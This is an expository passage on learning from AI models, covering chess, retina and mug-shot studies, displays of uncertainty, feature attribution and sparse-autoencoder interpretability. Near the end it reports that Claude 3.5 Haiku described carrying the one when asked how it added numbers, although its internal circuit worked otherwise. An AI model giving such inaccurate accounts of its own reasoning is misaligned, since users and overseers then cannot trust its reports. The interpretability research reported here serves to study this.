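These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen puzzles. Such a group might also have improved, simply by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility, though they think that players at this level already look for strange moves. They describe the grandmaster results only as a proof of concept. They did include the comparison when the student was a machine, and found that an early version of AlphaZero learned faster from examples of a concept than from random positions from the same program's games.

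It is also unclear what the grandmasters understood. In one puzzle, the natural move is to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to attack from another square, which tempts Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3 anyway. The only difference is the pawn's position, but this weakens the king's defences so much that White can later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better with the pawn on h6 but would be lost if it had not moved. This explains causally why the detour works, and anyone with a chess program can check the explanation by moving the pawn back. But the researchers found it hard to say what this puzzle had in common with others based on the same concept, even though grandmasters could apparently apply the concept in new positions.

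### Magnus Carlsen in 2019

Chess players had already been learning from AlphaZero without access to its internal activity. DeepMind published ten of its games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019), Peter Heine Nielsen, who led world champion Magnus Carlsen's team of analysts, recalls that the mathematical formula in DeepMind's first paper did not help players. The games helped more, and so did the book *Game Changer*, published in January 2019. For the book, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan guessed why AlphaZero played as it did, then asked DeepMind to run experiments that could confirm or refute their guesses.

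AlphaZero often pushed the h-pawn, at the edge of the board, towards the enemy king. An advanced pawn there takes away the king's escape squares, which can be worth more than another pawn elsewhere. Carlsen began using this idea in 2019. In June that year he said that he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and credited AlphaZero and the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta looked for the same influence in the records of the top ten players. According to Michael Nielsen's summary of their paper, Carlsen advanced his h-pawn early more than four times as often with White in 2019 as before, and nearly three times as often with Black. He used the Sicilian Defence in 45% of his games with Black, up from less than 10%. The other nine players' styles changed little. Carlsen lost no classical games that year and gained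 37 rating points, while six of the others lost points and none gained more than 6.

These figures are consistent with learning from AlphaZero, but are weak evidence that AlphaZero made Carlsen stronger. Everyone could study the same games, and in any group of ten, one player must have the best year. Carlsen was also working with Dubov's ideas. In Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that players have adopted several of the program's ideas, but doubts that these ideas explain much of Carlsen's success. He points out that Carlsen has lost games since, and thinks that better endgame study or copying Carlsen's physical training would help most top players more.

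It is more certain that the style of play changed than that the change helped. People also needed a lot of help to learn from the games. They could understand a few hundred games because players already shared a language for describing them, and two skilled authors spent months turning them into general ideas. There is no such shared language for the pairs in the health study, and testing a guess about them would require more than asking a program to play another game.

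### Retinas and faces

Outside games, researchers can't check an idea just by replaying a position. In 2018 a team at Google showed that a neural network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that the difference was visible.

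Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out which features such a network uses and to teach them to people. They trained their own network and examined pictures highlighting the parts of the retina that affected its answers. They used these pictures to form 14 hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ. When they measured new photographs, nine of the differences were statistically significant, and five of those nine were replicated in a further set. For example, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and were darker around the optic nerve.

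The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists told the sexes apart no better than chance and no better than 31 people without medical training. Their improvement after training was large and statistically significant. Only about a third of the 14 original hypotheses had survived testing, so teaching all of them from the highlighted pictures would have meant teaching mostly unconfirmed claims. The improvement also doesn't show that the network relied on these five differences. The ophthalmologists may have learned signs that distinguish the sexes but that the network doesn't use, which would be a discovery about eyes without explaining the network.

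Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used a similar approach to study why judges jail some defendants before trial. They trained a network on mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Much of the variation in the judges' decisions could not be predicted from the data, but the face alone accounted for up to half of the variation that an algorithm could predict.

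To find out which facial features the network relied on, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network that generates realistic faces. They altered artificial faces step by step so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell, and asked people to describe what had changed. Bocconi University reports that more than 30% of participants mentioned how well groomed the faces were. Another trait was a heavy or full face. In the real decisions, defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced were less likely to go to jail, even after the researchers accounted for race, other demographic facts, and facial traits that psychologists had already studied. The researchers also checked whether ordinary people or experts already knew of these traits, and report that neither group did.

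The procedure reduced thousands of pixels to two easily named traits, which people then named. But grooming is still only a possible cause of the judges' decisions. A defendant who has been sleeping on the street may look unkempt and also have no address, and a judge might order jail because of the missing address. To test whether grooming itself affects the decision, researchers could give judges identical case files with differently groomed photographs of the same person. Ludwig and Mullainathan present their results as hypotheses and argue that producing good hypotheses is valuable in itself.

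| Study | What people learned from | What people could do afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | Explanations by language models | No better than with examples alone | Older models |
| Schut and colleagues | AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles | Solve 47% of new puzzles, up from 25% | Four people and no comparison group |
| Delavari and colleagues | Five tested differences between retinas | Tell male from female retinas above chance | May not be what the network uses |
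| Ludwig and Mullainathan | Artificially altered faces | Name two traits linked to jailing | Traits may not be causes |

### Feeling that one understands

All of these researchers tested what people could do, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how each one works. After trying to write an explanation, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices than for facts such as the names of capital cities, perhaps because people can see and use a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

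The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett applied this idea to science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They warn that researchers who use AI may believe they understand a subject more deeply than they do because the system predicts it well. Researchers may also think they are considering every possible explanation when they are considering only those the AI can test. And they may think the AI is free of any point of view, although its data and design reflect its makers' choices. If most scientists used the same tools, they could produce more results while understanding less.

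If the health study had no questions about loneliness or night shifts, no list of candidate causes made from its data could include them. A team with a million candidates might still feel that it had covered everything relevant to diabetes.

The experiments provide some support for the first warning. In the group whose highlights were only 55% correct, people predicted the AI barely better than chance, but 37% agreed that they understood how it worked. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the explanations were related to their actual scores only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly. People therefore could not use the feeling of understanding to detect a bad explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists trusted two popular interpretability tools too much and misused them. In their own first experiment, people who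 saw the two-variable formula were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw neither the formula nor a short list of variables, but there was no such difference in the second.

Messeri and Crockett's broader claim about science is harder to test, and there are reasonable replies to it. Scientists have always relied on instruments and colleagues whose work they don't fully understand. A chemist can use a mass spectrometer without knowing how to build one, although other experts understand how it works and when it fails, which may not be true of an opaque model. AI can also widen the range of ideas that scientists consider. Neither judges nor psychologists had proposed grooming as an influence on jailing until a network drew attention to faces. Finally, testing for an illusion of understanding can help correct it. Rozenblit and Keil reduced the illusion just by asking for an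 explanation, and a laboratory could ask its researchers to predict the results of new experiments before seeing the model's answer.

### From thirteen concepts to a million pairs

All of these experiments were much smaller than the health study. The largest formula had eight variables, and people who saw it simulated the model worse than people who saw no formula. Four world champions studied 13 chess concepts between them, the ophthalmologists learned five differences, and the mug shot study produced two traits. In each of the last three studies, researchers or their software had already discarded most of what the network contained.

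The grandmasters saw about 12 puzzles for each concept. If each puzzle took ten minutes, a concept would take about two hours to study. At that rate, fifty groups of variables would take about 100 hours, which is less than a university course. A million separate pairs would take about two million hours, and the students might still get half of the new cases wrong.

Fifty groups also form 1,225 pairs, any of which might be related, and a person can think about only a few at once. Medical students master larger subjects, but they spend years on them and learn from textbooks in which other people have already organised the material and checked most of it. Researchers have yet to test whether anyone could learn fifty new, connected concepts from a model without such a textbook.

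## Experiments on error bars and other displays of uncertainty

Someone who learns fifty groups of variables from a model also needs to know how much to trust each one. Scientists usually show this with an error bar, a line on a chart that marks a range of plausible values around an estimate. The usual error bar on a candidate cause covers only one of four reasons for doubt, though a reader may assume it covers them all.

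### Four uncertainties about one protein

Suppose half of the 500,000 people in the health study have a high level of a certain blood protein. Over the next year, 1,320 of these 250,000 people develop diabetes, compared with 1,100 of the other 250,000. The risk ratio is 1,320 ÷ 1,100, or 1.20. The p-value is 0.0000076, slightly below the cut-off of 0.00001 for a list of a million pairs, so the system selects the protein as a candidate cause of diabetes.

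| Uncertainty | What might be wrong | With ten times as many similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The ratio in the whole population is, say, 1.12 | Falls by about two thirds |
| False selection | The protein and diabetes are unrelated, and the pair passed by luck | Falls |
| Causal doubt | Obesity raises both the protein and the risk, or early diabetes raises the protein | Stays the same |
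| Faulty explanation | An explanation names the protein, but the model relies on something else | Stays the same |

The usual error bar is a 95% confidence interval, which covers only sampling error. For a risk ratio, researchers calculate it on a logarithmic scale:

ln(1.20) ± 1.96 × √(1/1,320 − 1/250,000 + 1/1,100 − 1/250,000)

Converted back to a ratio, the interval is 1.11 to 1.30. With the same proportions among 5 million people, it would be 1.17 to 1.23, and among 500 million, 1.197 to 1.203. The interval would narrow around 1.20 just as fast if obesity produced the whole correlation.

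The 95% means that if many researchers repeated the study with the same method, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true ratio. The Psychonomic Society's *The 95% Stepford Interval* explains that it is a fallacy to conclude that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true ratio. This mistake is especially serious for the protein, because the system picked it out of 5 billion pairs for its unusually strong correlation.

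### The chance that a correlation is real

If nearly all the pairs are unrelated, luck should give about 5,000 of them a p-value between 0.000007 and 0.000008, because that range covers a millionth of all possible p-values. Suppose the system finds 12,500 pairs in this range. About 40% of them are then probably false. Efron calls this share the local false discovery rate:

local false discovery rate = pairs expected by luck at this strength ÷ pairs found at this strength

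The protein therefore has only a 60% chance of being correlated with diabetes, even though just 5% of the whole list is false and the protein's confidence interval lies entirely above 1. The 60% is more useful to a reader than the interval, but it still concerns only the correlation, not whether the protein causes diabetes.

### How strong a confounder would have to be

In the 1950s, some scientists suggested that a hidden factor might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that a hidden factor could fully explain this difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody could name a plausible one. Researchers call this kind of calculation a sensitivity analysis.

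Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding reduced it to a single number, the E-value, in 2017. Suppose a confounder is *a* times as common among people with high protein as among the others, and multiplies the risk of diabetes by *b*. The largest risk ratio that it can produce by itself is:

a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the size that *a* and *b* would both need to be to produce the observed risk ratio, RR:

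E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

This gives 1.69 for the protein and 17.5 for smoking. A confounder can be weaker in one respect if it is stronger in the other, so one that is twice as common among people with high protein and multiplies the risk by 1.5 could also produce a ratio of 1.20. These figures assume the worst case, in which everyone with high protein has the confounder. If only 40% of them have it, compared with 20% of the others, it must multiply the risk by 2.25 to produce the same ratio. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes by more than that, so it could explain the whole ratio if nobody had recorded the participants' weight.

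The E-value stays at 1.69 however many similar people join the study, so it is a much better guide to doubt about causation than the confidence interval. However, it does not show how likely a confounder of that strength is, and it does not account for the possibility that early diabetes raises the protein. It would also be a crude filter for a million pairs. An E-value of 3 requires a risk ratio of 1.8, so a system that kept only pairs with E-values above 3 would discard every real cause with a smaller effect.

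### Sets of possible explanations

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that should include the correct one at a chosen rate. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version. To apply it to the health study, researchers would need some candidates whose explanations they already knew. Suppose they picked 999 at random from the list, and experiments showed whether each was a cause, an effect, the result of a confounder, or luck. A classifier, which can be an opaque model, gives every candidate a probability for each of these four explanations. The researchers then proceed as follows:

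1. For each of the 999, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct explanation from 1.
2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the score in position 0.9 × (999 + 1), or 900. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new candidate, keep every explanation with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the classifier gives the protein 40% for luck, 30% for a confounder, 18% for a cause and 12% for an effect, the set contains the first three explanations. Such sets include the correct explanation for at least 90% of new candidates on average, even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

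The guarantee holds only if the new candidates resemble the 999 known ones. In practice, experimenters test the candidates that already seem plausible, so the known cases would be a biased sample and the guarantee would not hold for the rest of the list.

The guarantee also holds only on average. In the health study, a method that predicted "no diabetes" for everyone would be right for 99.5% of people and wrong for all 2,420 who developed the disease. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual without further assumptions, although some published work describes conformal sets as "personalized". A set also doesn't show which of its members are more likely. In a test on cervical cell images that several experts had labelled, *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that the sets reliably contained the true class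 but often included unlikely ones too.

### Error bars on feature attributions

An explanation of a model can have its own error bars. To compute Shapley values, a common kind of feature attribution, software starts from the model's average prediction and reveals a patient's measurements in random order. A protein's score is the average change in the prediction when the software reveals that protein. The score's error bar reflects only the limited number of orders sampled. If the changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, 400 orders give a standard error of 0.1 points, and 40,000 give 0.01.

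In 2021 Dylan Slack and colleagues published Bayesian versions of two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP. These versions give a range for each score and estimate how much more computation is needed to narrow that range to a chosen width.

Researchers can get a more informative range by changing the model. They can retrain it on different samples of patients, or use a method by Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici that finds a variable's highest and lowest importance across the Rashomon set, which is the set of nearly equally accurate models. If the protein's importance ranges from zero to very high, some accurate models don't use it at all.

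None of these ranges shows whether the attribution is faithful. A method that always attributes the effect of waist size to the protein will give nearly the same wrong score every time, so its error bar will be narrow. Only a separate test of faithfulness would reveal the mistake.

### How people read error bars

Even a correct error bar can mislead, because bars that show different quantities look the same. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles from 2012 in *Nature Methods*. In 49% of cases, error bars showed the standard error, which measures uncertainty about an average. In 42%, they showed the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. With 1,000 people, a standard deviation bar is about 32 times as long as a standard error bar.

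Belia and colleagues, in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), tested 473 researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine. Each adjusted the distance between two averages, shown with error bars, until the difference seemed just statistically significant. For independent and equally precise averages, the right distance is about 2.8 standard errors. At this distance, 95% confidence intervals overlap by more than half the length of one arm, while bars of one standard error don't touch. Many researchers didn't adequately distinguish the two kinds of bar. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) describe another study in which researchers agreed, on average, with more than three of six false statements about confidence intervals.

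Hofman and colleagues tested how the type of error bar affects decisions. Participants imagined sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid an average of 104 metres instead of 100. Single slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 57%, which made it worth 17.50 Ice Dollars. Some participants saw confidence intervals for the averages, which extended about a metre on each side and did not overlap. Others saw prediction intervals, which cover 95% of single slides and overlapped almost completely.

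In the first experiment, with 1,743 people, those who saw confidence intervals expected to win 86% of the time, while those who saw prediction intervals expected to win 67%. Captions that explained both intervals reduced the difference in what people would pay but did not remove it. A second experiment, with 1,830 people, added two displays. One showed confidence intervals on an axis long enough to show single slides. The other was an animation, called a hypothetical outcome plot, that showed a random slide of each boulder 2.5 times a second.

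| Display | Average payment for a boulder worth 17.50 | Standard deviation that people expected (true value 15.3 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 | about 11 m |
| Confidence intervals on a longer axis | 70 | about 11 m |
| Prediction intervals | 52 | about 17.5 m |
| Animation | 49 | about 17.5 m |

Everyone overpaid, but people who saw how much single slides varied overpaid much less. They were also better at recognising a large effect. When the special boulder won 76% of the time instead of 57%, their estimates of its chances rose by 10 percentage points, but by only 3 among people who saw ordinary confidence intervals. The participants were members of the public, but later experiments found that medical professionals, data scientists and professors also overestimate treatment effects when a chart shows only uncertainty about the average.

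Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, also found advantages for animation. But animation would work badly for the protein, because drawing one random person from each group per frame would show one extra case of diabetes in about 1,100 frames, or one every seven and a half minutes.

*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared eight displays and found that even a small design choice, marking the averages, slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. Some authors avoid these problems by showing no uncertainty. According to *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), they fear confusing readers and making the data seem questionable, among other reasons, but readers then have to guess how much the results vary.

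### Giving people a set of answers

People often do better with conformal sets than without help, but the benefit varies. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, had 600 people identify occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from voices. For each task, 50 people worked without help, and 50 worked with each of three kinds of set. Ordinary conformal sets were designed to include the right answer 90% of the time overall. Another kind was designed to do so within every group, such as younger and older people in the photographs.

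The ordinary sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and by 8% for photographs of older people. With equal coverage, the odds rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people. The model was less accurate for older people, so it had to list many more occupations to include the right one 90% of the time, and long lists helped less. The fall for older people was small enough to be chance, but equal coverage widened the difference between groups in all three tasks. Guaranteeing the same coverage for every kind of candidate cause might have a similar effect, with the least understood candidates all getting the same set of four explanations.

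Sets can also limit what people can choose. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. An AI scored each possible move, and players could choose only moves with scores close to the best. With a suitable limit, players did about 30% better than people without help and over 2% better than the AI alone. They didn't have to judge when to trust the AI. The researchers could find the best limit by trial and error because the game gave a score after every round, but choices between candidate causes rarely get such quick feedback.

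Outside such a game, people can use a set as they like. Hullman and colleagues describe some people who decide on an answer and then check whether the set includes it, and others who consider only the answers in the set. Clinicians have described using sets to rule out dangerous conditions. The coverage guarantee doesn't show which approach is best.

Some uncertainty can't be calculated, but a display can describe it in words. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) ran three experiments with 923 people who played the operator of an electricity grid in an area at risk of fire. Participants saw a forecast interval for wind speed and chose whether to cut the power in case the wind exceeded 50 miles an hour. The payments made cutting the power worthwhile if the chance of such wind was above 35%. Adding a statement that forecasters had low or high confidence changed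 people's decisions, and several versions using symbols, colour or blur worked about as well as words. A chart could put "low confidence that this is a cause" beside the protein's interval, but someone would have to make that judgement for each candidate.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

Biologists who use AlphaFold see a display of uncertainty with each prediction. The system gives every amino acid in a predicted protein a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which is its estimate of how accurately it has placed that amino acid relative to its neighbours. To measure the true accuracy, researchers take all neighbours within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), calculate the percentage of distances to them that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four percentages. For example, percentages of 60, 80, 95 and 100 give an accuracy of about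 84. AlphaFold's public database colours scores above 90 dark blue, 70 to 90 light blue, 50 to 70 yellow, and lower scores orange. In the first release for human proteins, 58% of amino acids scored above 70 and 36% above 90.

AlphaFold2's confidence scores are well calibrated on average. When its developers tested them on 10,795 protein chains of known structure, true accuracy rose almost point for point with predicted accuracy. The correlation was 0.76, so the score for a particular protein could still be far from its true accuracy. This calibration was possible because laboratories had already determined many structures, but nobody has a comparable collection of candidate causes with known explanations.

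The colours can still mislead people who expect too much from them. If a flexible link joins two rigid parts of a protein, both parts may be dark blue although the angle between them is only a guess. AlphaFold shows this uncertainty in a separate chart, which a reader may not open. Some segments fold only when they attach to another molecule, and AlphaFold may show the folded shape with a high score without indicating that it depends on the other molecule. A mutation that ruins a protein may hardly change its score.

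A high score also doesn't mean that a prediction is as accurate as a measurement. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues reported that AlphaFold's predictions differed from laboratory structures by a median of 1.0 ångström, compared with 0.6 between laboratory structures of the same protein in different crystals.

### From separate error bars to a picture

AlphaFold's colours make doubtful regions easy to see because each amino acid has a place in a visible shape, but a million candidate causes have no such shape.

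A million separate error bars would also leave out how the errors are related. Suppose ten links form a chain from poverty to heart disease, and each has a 90% chance of being causal. With those same ten figures, the whole chain has a 35% chance of being right if the errors are independent, a 90% chance if the links are all right or all wrong together, and no chance if exactly one link is always wrong.

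People who look through many charts also tend to notice patterns that arose by chance. Zgraggen (2018) tested this with artificial data whose true relationships were known, and more than 60% of the insights people reported were false. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) found in *Odds and insights* that several displays of uncertainty led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction for the number of comparisons.

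In 2005 Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed how to widen the intervals in a list of selected findings so that, on average, at most 5% of the intervals miss the true value. With a million pairs selected from 5 billion, each pair needs a 99.999% interval instead of a 95% one. The protein's interval then becomes 1.002 to 1.44, which shows much more clearly how weak the evidence is. The wider intervals still do not account for confounders.

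Grouping shortens the list and can average out some measurement error, but it hides which members of a group are causes and which merely follow them. Broad groups may also have uninformative names. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) tested sets that can replace several specific labels with a general one. It reports that its researchers preferred these sets in 52% of ratings on one data set and 58% on another, but found labels as broad as "object" unhelpful. This is weak evidence because they were rating their own method.

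Researchers can use a ranking to decide what to examine first, but it doesn't show how close the candidates are, and candidates whose estimates are too high by chance tend to rank near the top. Suppose the average risk ratio on a list is 1.20, and chance contributes as much to the differences between estimates as real differences do. A candidate with an estimated ratio of 1.40 then has a true ratio of about 1.30 on average. Researchers can give each candidate a range of ranks instead of a single rank. If most ratios on the list are between 1.1 and 1.3, a candidate's range might run from near the top to near the bottom.

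## Experiments on models: what interpretability methods recover

A rank or an error bar doesn't show how a model uses a candidate cause. Researchers have to examine the model to find that out. This is easier than examining a patient in one respect, because they can record every number inside a trained network, change any of them, and rerun the network as often as they like.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

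Feature attribution gives each input variable a score for its part in one prediction. The most common scores are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. With n variables, the score of variable i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of variables other than i. |S| is the number of variables in S, and v(S) is the model's average prediction given only the values of those variables. The second bracket is therefore the change in the average prediction from adding variable i to S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the variables in which exactly those in S come before i.

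Suppose a model adds 10 percentage points to the predicted risk of diabetes for each standard deviation of waist size, and ignores body fat. The two measurements have a correlation of 0.9, and a patient is one standard deviation above average on both. People with this much body fat have waists 0.9 standard deviations above average, so learning the patient's body fat before their waist size raises the expected prediction by 9 points.

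| Order | Change from waist size | Change from body fat |
|---|---|---|
| Waist size first | 10 | 0 |
| Body fat first | 1 | 9 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Body fat gets nearly half the credit although the model never uses it. Some software avoids this by filling in unknown measurements from randomly chosen people, regardless of the known measurements. Waist size then scores 10 and body fat scores 0, which is faithful to the model. But if training had happened to produce a model that relied on body fat instead, the scores would be reversed, and a researcher looking for causes might discard waist size.

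Attribution methods can rate a variable as unimportant even when it is a real cause. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, trained linear models, random forests and neural networks on simulated data with nine variables and a known causal structure. Some variables were rated as unimportant although they were highly correlated with the outcome and critical to the causal system. For example, if exercise lowers blood pressure only by reducing weight, adding exercise data to a model that already includes weight won't improve its predictions. Exercise may then score close to zero, though a doctor could recommend it. Vowels suggests measuring how strongly each variable is related to the outcome by itself, or using causal discovery. In the health study, this would produce the list of pairs again.

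*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a more general limit, which applies to methods that meet two conditions. The scores for a prediction must add up to its difference from the average prediction, and the scores for the sum of two models must equal the sums of their separate scores. Shapley values meet both conditions. Suppose only one protein affects a model's predictions, the average predicted risk is 10%, and one patient's is 20%. The protein's score must be 10 percentage points, whether the predicted risk is still rising with the protein at this patient's level or peaked at a lower level and is now falling. Someone who had only the score could do no better than guess whether a little less protein would lower the prediction.

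The theorem requires a flexible class of models, and it does not establish how often the problem occurs in real ones. Lowering the protein slightly in the data and running the model again is also an easy way to answer this particular question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, but that scores for whole groups can succeed.

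Even if the scores were perfect, people would have 50 billion of them to read, one for each of 100,000 variables in each of 500,000 people. That is ten times the number of pairs that the system searched.

### Why researchers look for directions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations a model performs between input and output. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer of the network computes results from this list and adds them to it. Many of those results come from neurons, units that each calculate one number.

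Early attempts to interpret networks one neuron at a time went badly. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. On this view, a network stores each feature as a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and it stores more features than it has neurons.

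This is possible because a long list of numbers has room for very many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Two random directions in a list of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by 1 ÷ √4,096, or about 0.016. If 20 features are active with a strength of 1, they change the reading of any other feature by about √20 × 0.016, or 0.07. This interference is tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once.

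### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites the activity x, the model's list of numbers at one point in the text, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is a direction in the dictionary, zⱼ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The zⱼ can't be negative, and most are zero. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the following loss as small as possible:

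L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises activity. λ sets the strength of the second penalty. If x is (3, 4), the dictionary could copy it with one feature for each number, at strengths 3 and 4, for a total activity of 7. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) would copy it equally well at strength 5. If 3 and 4 often occur together, training therefore favours the single feature. Some newer versions drop the activity penalty and instead limit how many features can be active.

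Researchers then work out what the entries mean and what they do:

1. Collect the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly, write a short description of what they have in common, and check whether it predicts which new passages will activate the feature. AI systems now do much of this labelling.
2. Set the feature to zero, run the rest of the network, and see how the output changes. Researchers can also turn the feature up, or replace it with another.
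3. Measure how much each active feature contributes to features in later layers and to the output. The strongest connections form a circuit, a proposed account of the steps between input and answer.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related kind of dictionary to study how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a circuit that ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This replacement was a causal intervention, but its result concerns only what happens inside the model.

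### The network that added with waves

The most complete success is still the small network that uses rotations to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Nanda, Lieberum and three colleagues trained it on 30% of the possible sums and published the details in 2023.

Two waves, a cosine and a sine, describe the position of the dial that the network in effect turns. For an input x, these are cos(wx) and sin(wx), where w is 2πk ÷ 113 and the whole number k determines how many times the dial goes round as x runs from 0 to 112. The network multiplies the waves for x and y and combines the products using a school formula:

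cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy)

A similar formula gives the sine. For each possible answer c, the network then calculates a score that depends on cos(w(x + y − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. For 50 + 80, the sum is 130, which is 17 modulo 113, so the score peaks at c = 17.

With a single wave, though, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network used five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6, because all five waves peak together only at the right answer.

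Nanda and colleagues noticed repeating patterns in the network's numbers, so they used a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves. A few frequencies made up nearly all of the network's representation of the inputs. Most neurons closely matched products of waves at a single frequency, and the output scores matched the final formula. Removing these frequencies from the output ruined the network's answers, but removing everything else did no harm.

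The explanation also showed that the waves had been growing steadily for thousands of passes through the training data before the network's accuracy on new sums suddenly improved, after roughly 10,000 passes. Accuracy did not reflect this growth until the network discarded what it had memorised.

Even this result does not automatically apply to other networks. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with slightly different designs could learn the same sums with a different procedure. The researchers also knew the right answer to every sum, an advantage nobody has with the health study.

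### The reading problem, one level down

Large language models have less tidy tasks. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers held that entry's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

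At a minute per entry, a person would need about 283 working years to read that dictionary, compared with a little over 8 for the million pairs. Skipping the roughly 65% of entries that never became active would still leave about a century of reading. To learn how the entries affect one another, a person would have to consider 578 trillion pairs, more than 100,000 times as many as in the health study.

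A dictionary of millions of features inside the model therefore poses the same reading problem as the list of candidate causes. Its one great advantage is that a researcher can switch off any feature within seconds and see what happens, whereas nobody can switch off poverty or a blood protein in 500,000 people. Software can run millions of these tests, but people then have to read the results.

The dictionary was also incomplete. It left up to 35% of the variation in the layer's activity unexplained. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them.

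Circuits add more work, because a person has to study a separate one for each piece of text. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. Anthropic said that a person needed a few hours to understand a circuit, even for a text of a few dozen words.

Some of those circuits justified the hours of work. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by using one group of features to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. A user who relied on that explanation would have misunderstood how the model added the numbers.

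Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* report that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern "boring" matters such as grammar. The researchers tried averaging the activity over a whole message before training the dictionary. If 100 features are active on each of 500 tokens, this reduces 50,000 activations to about 100.

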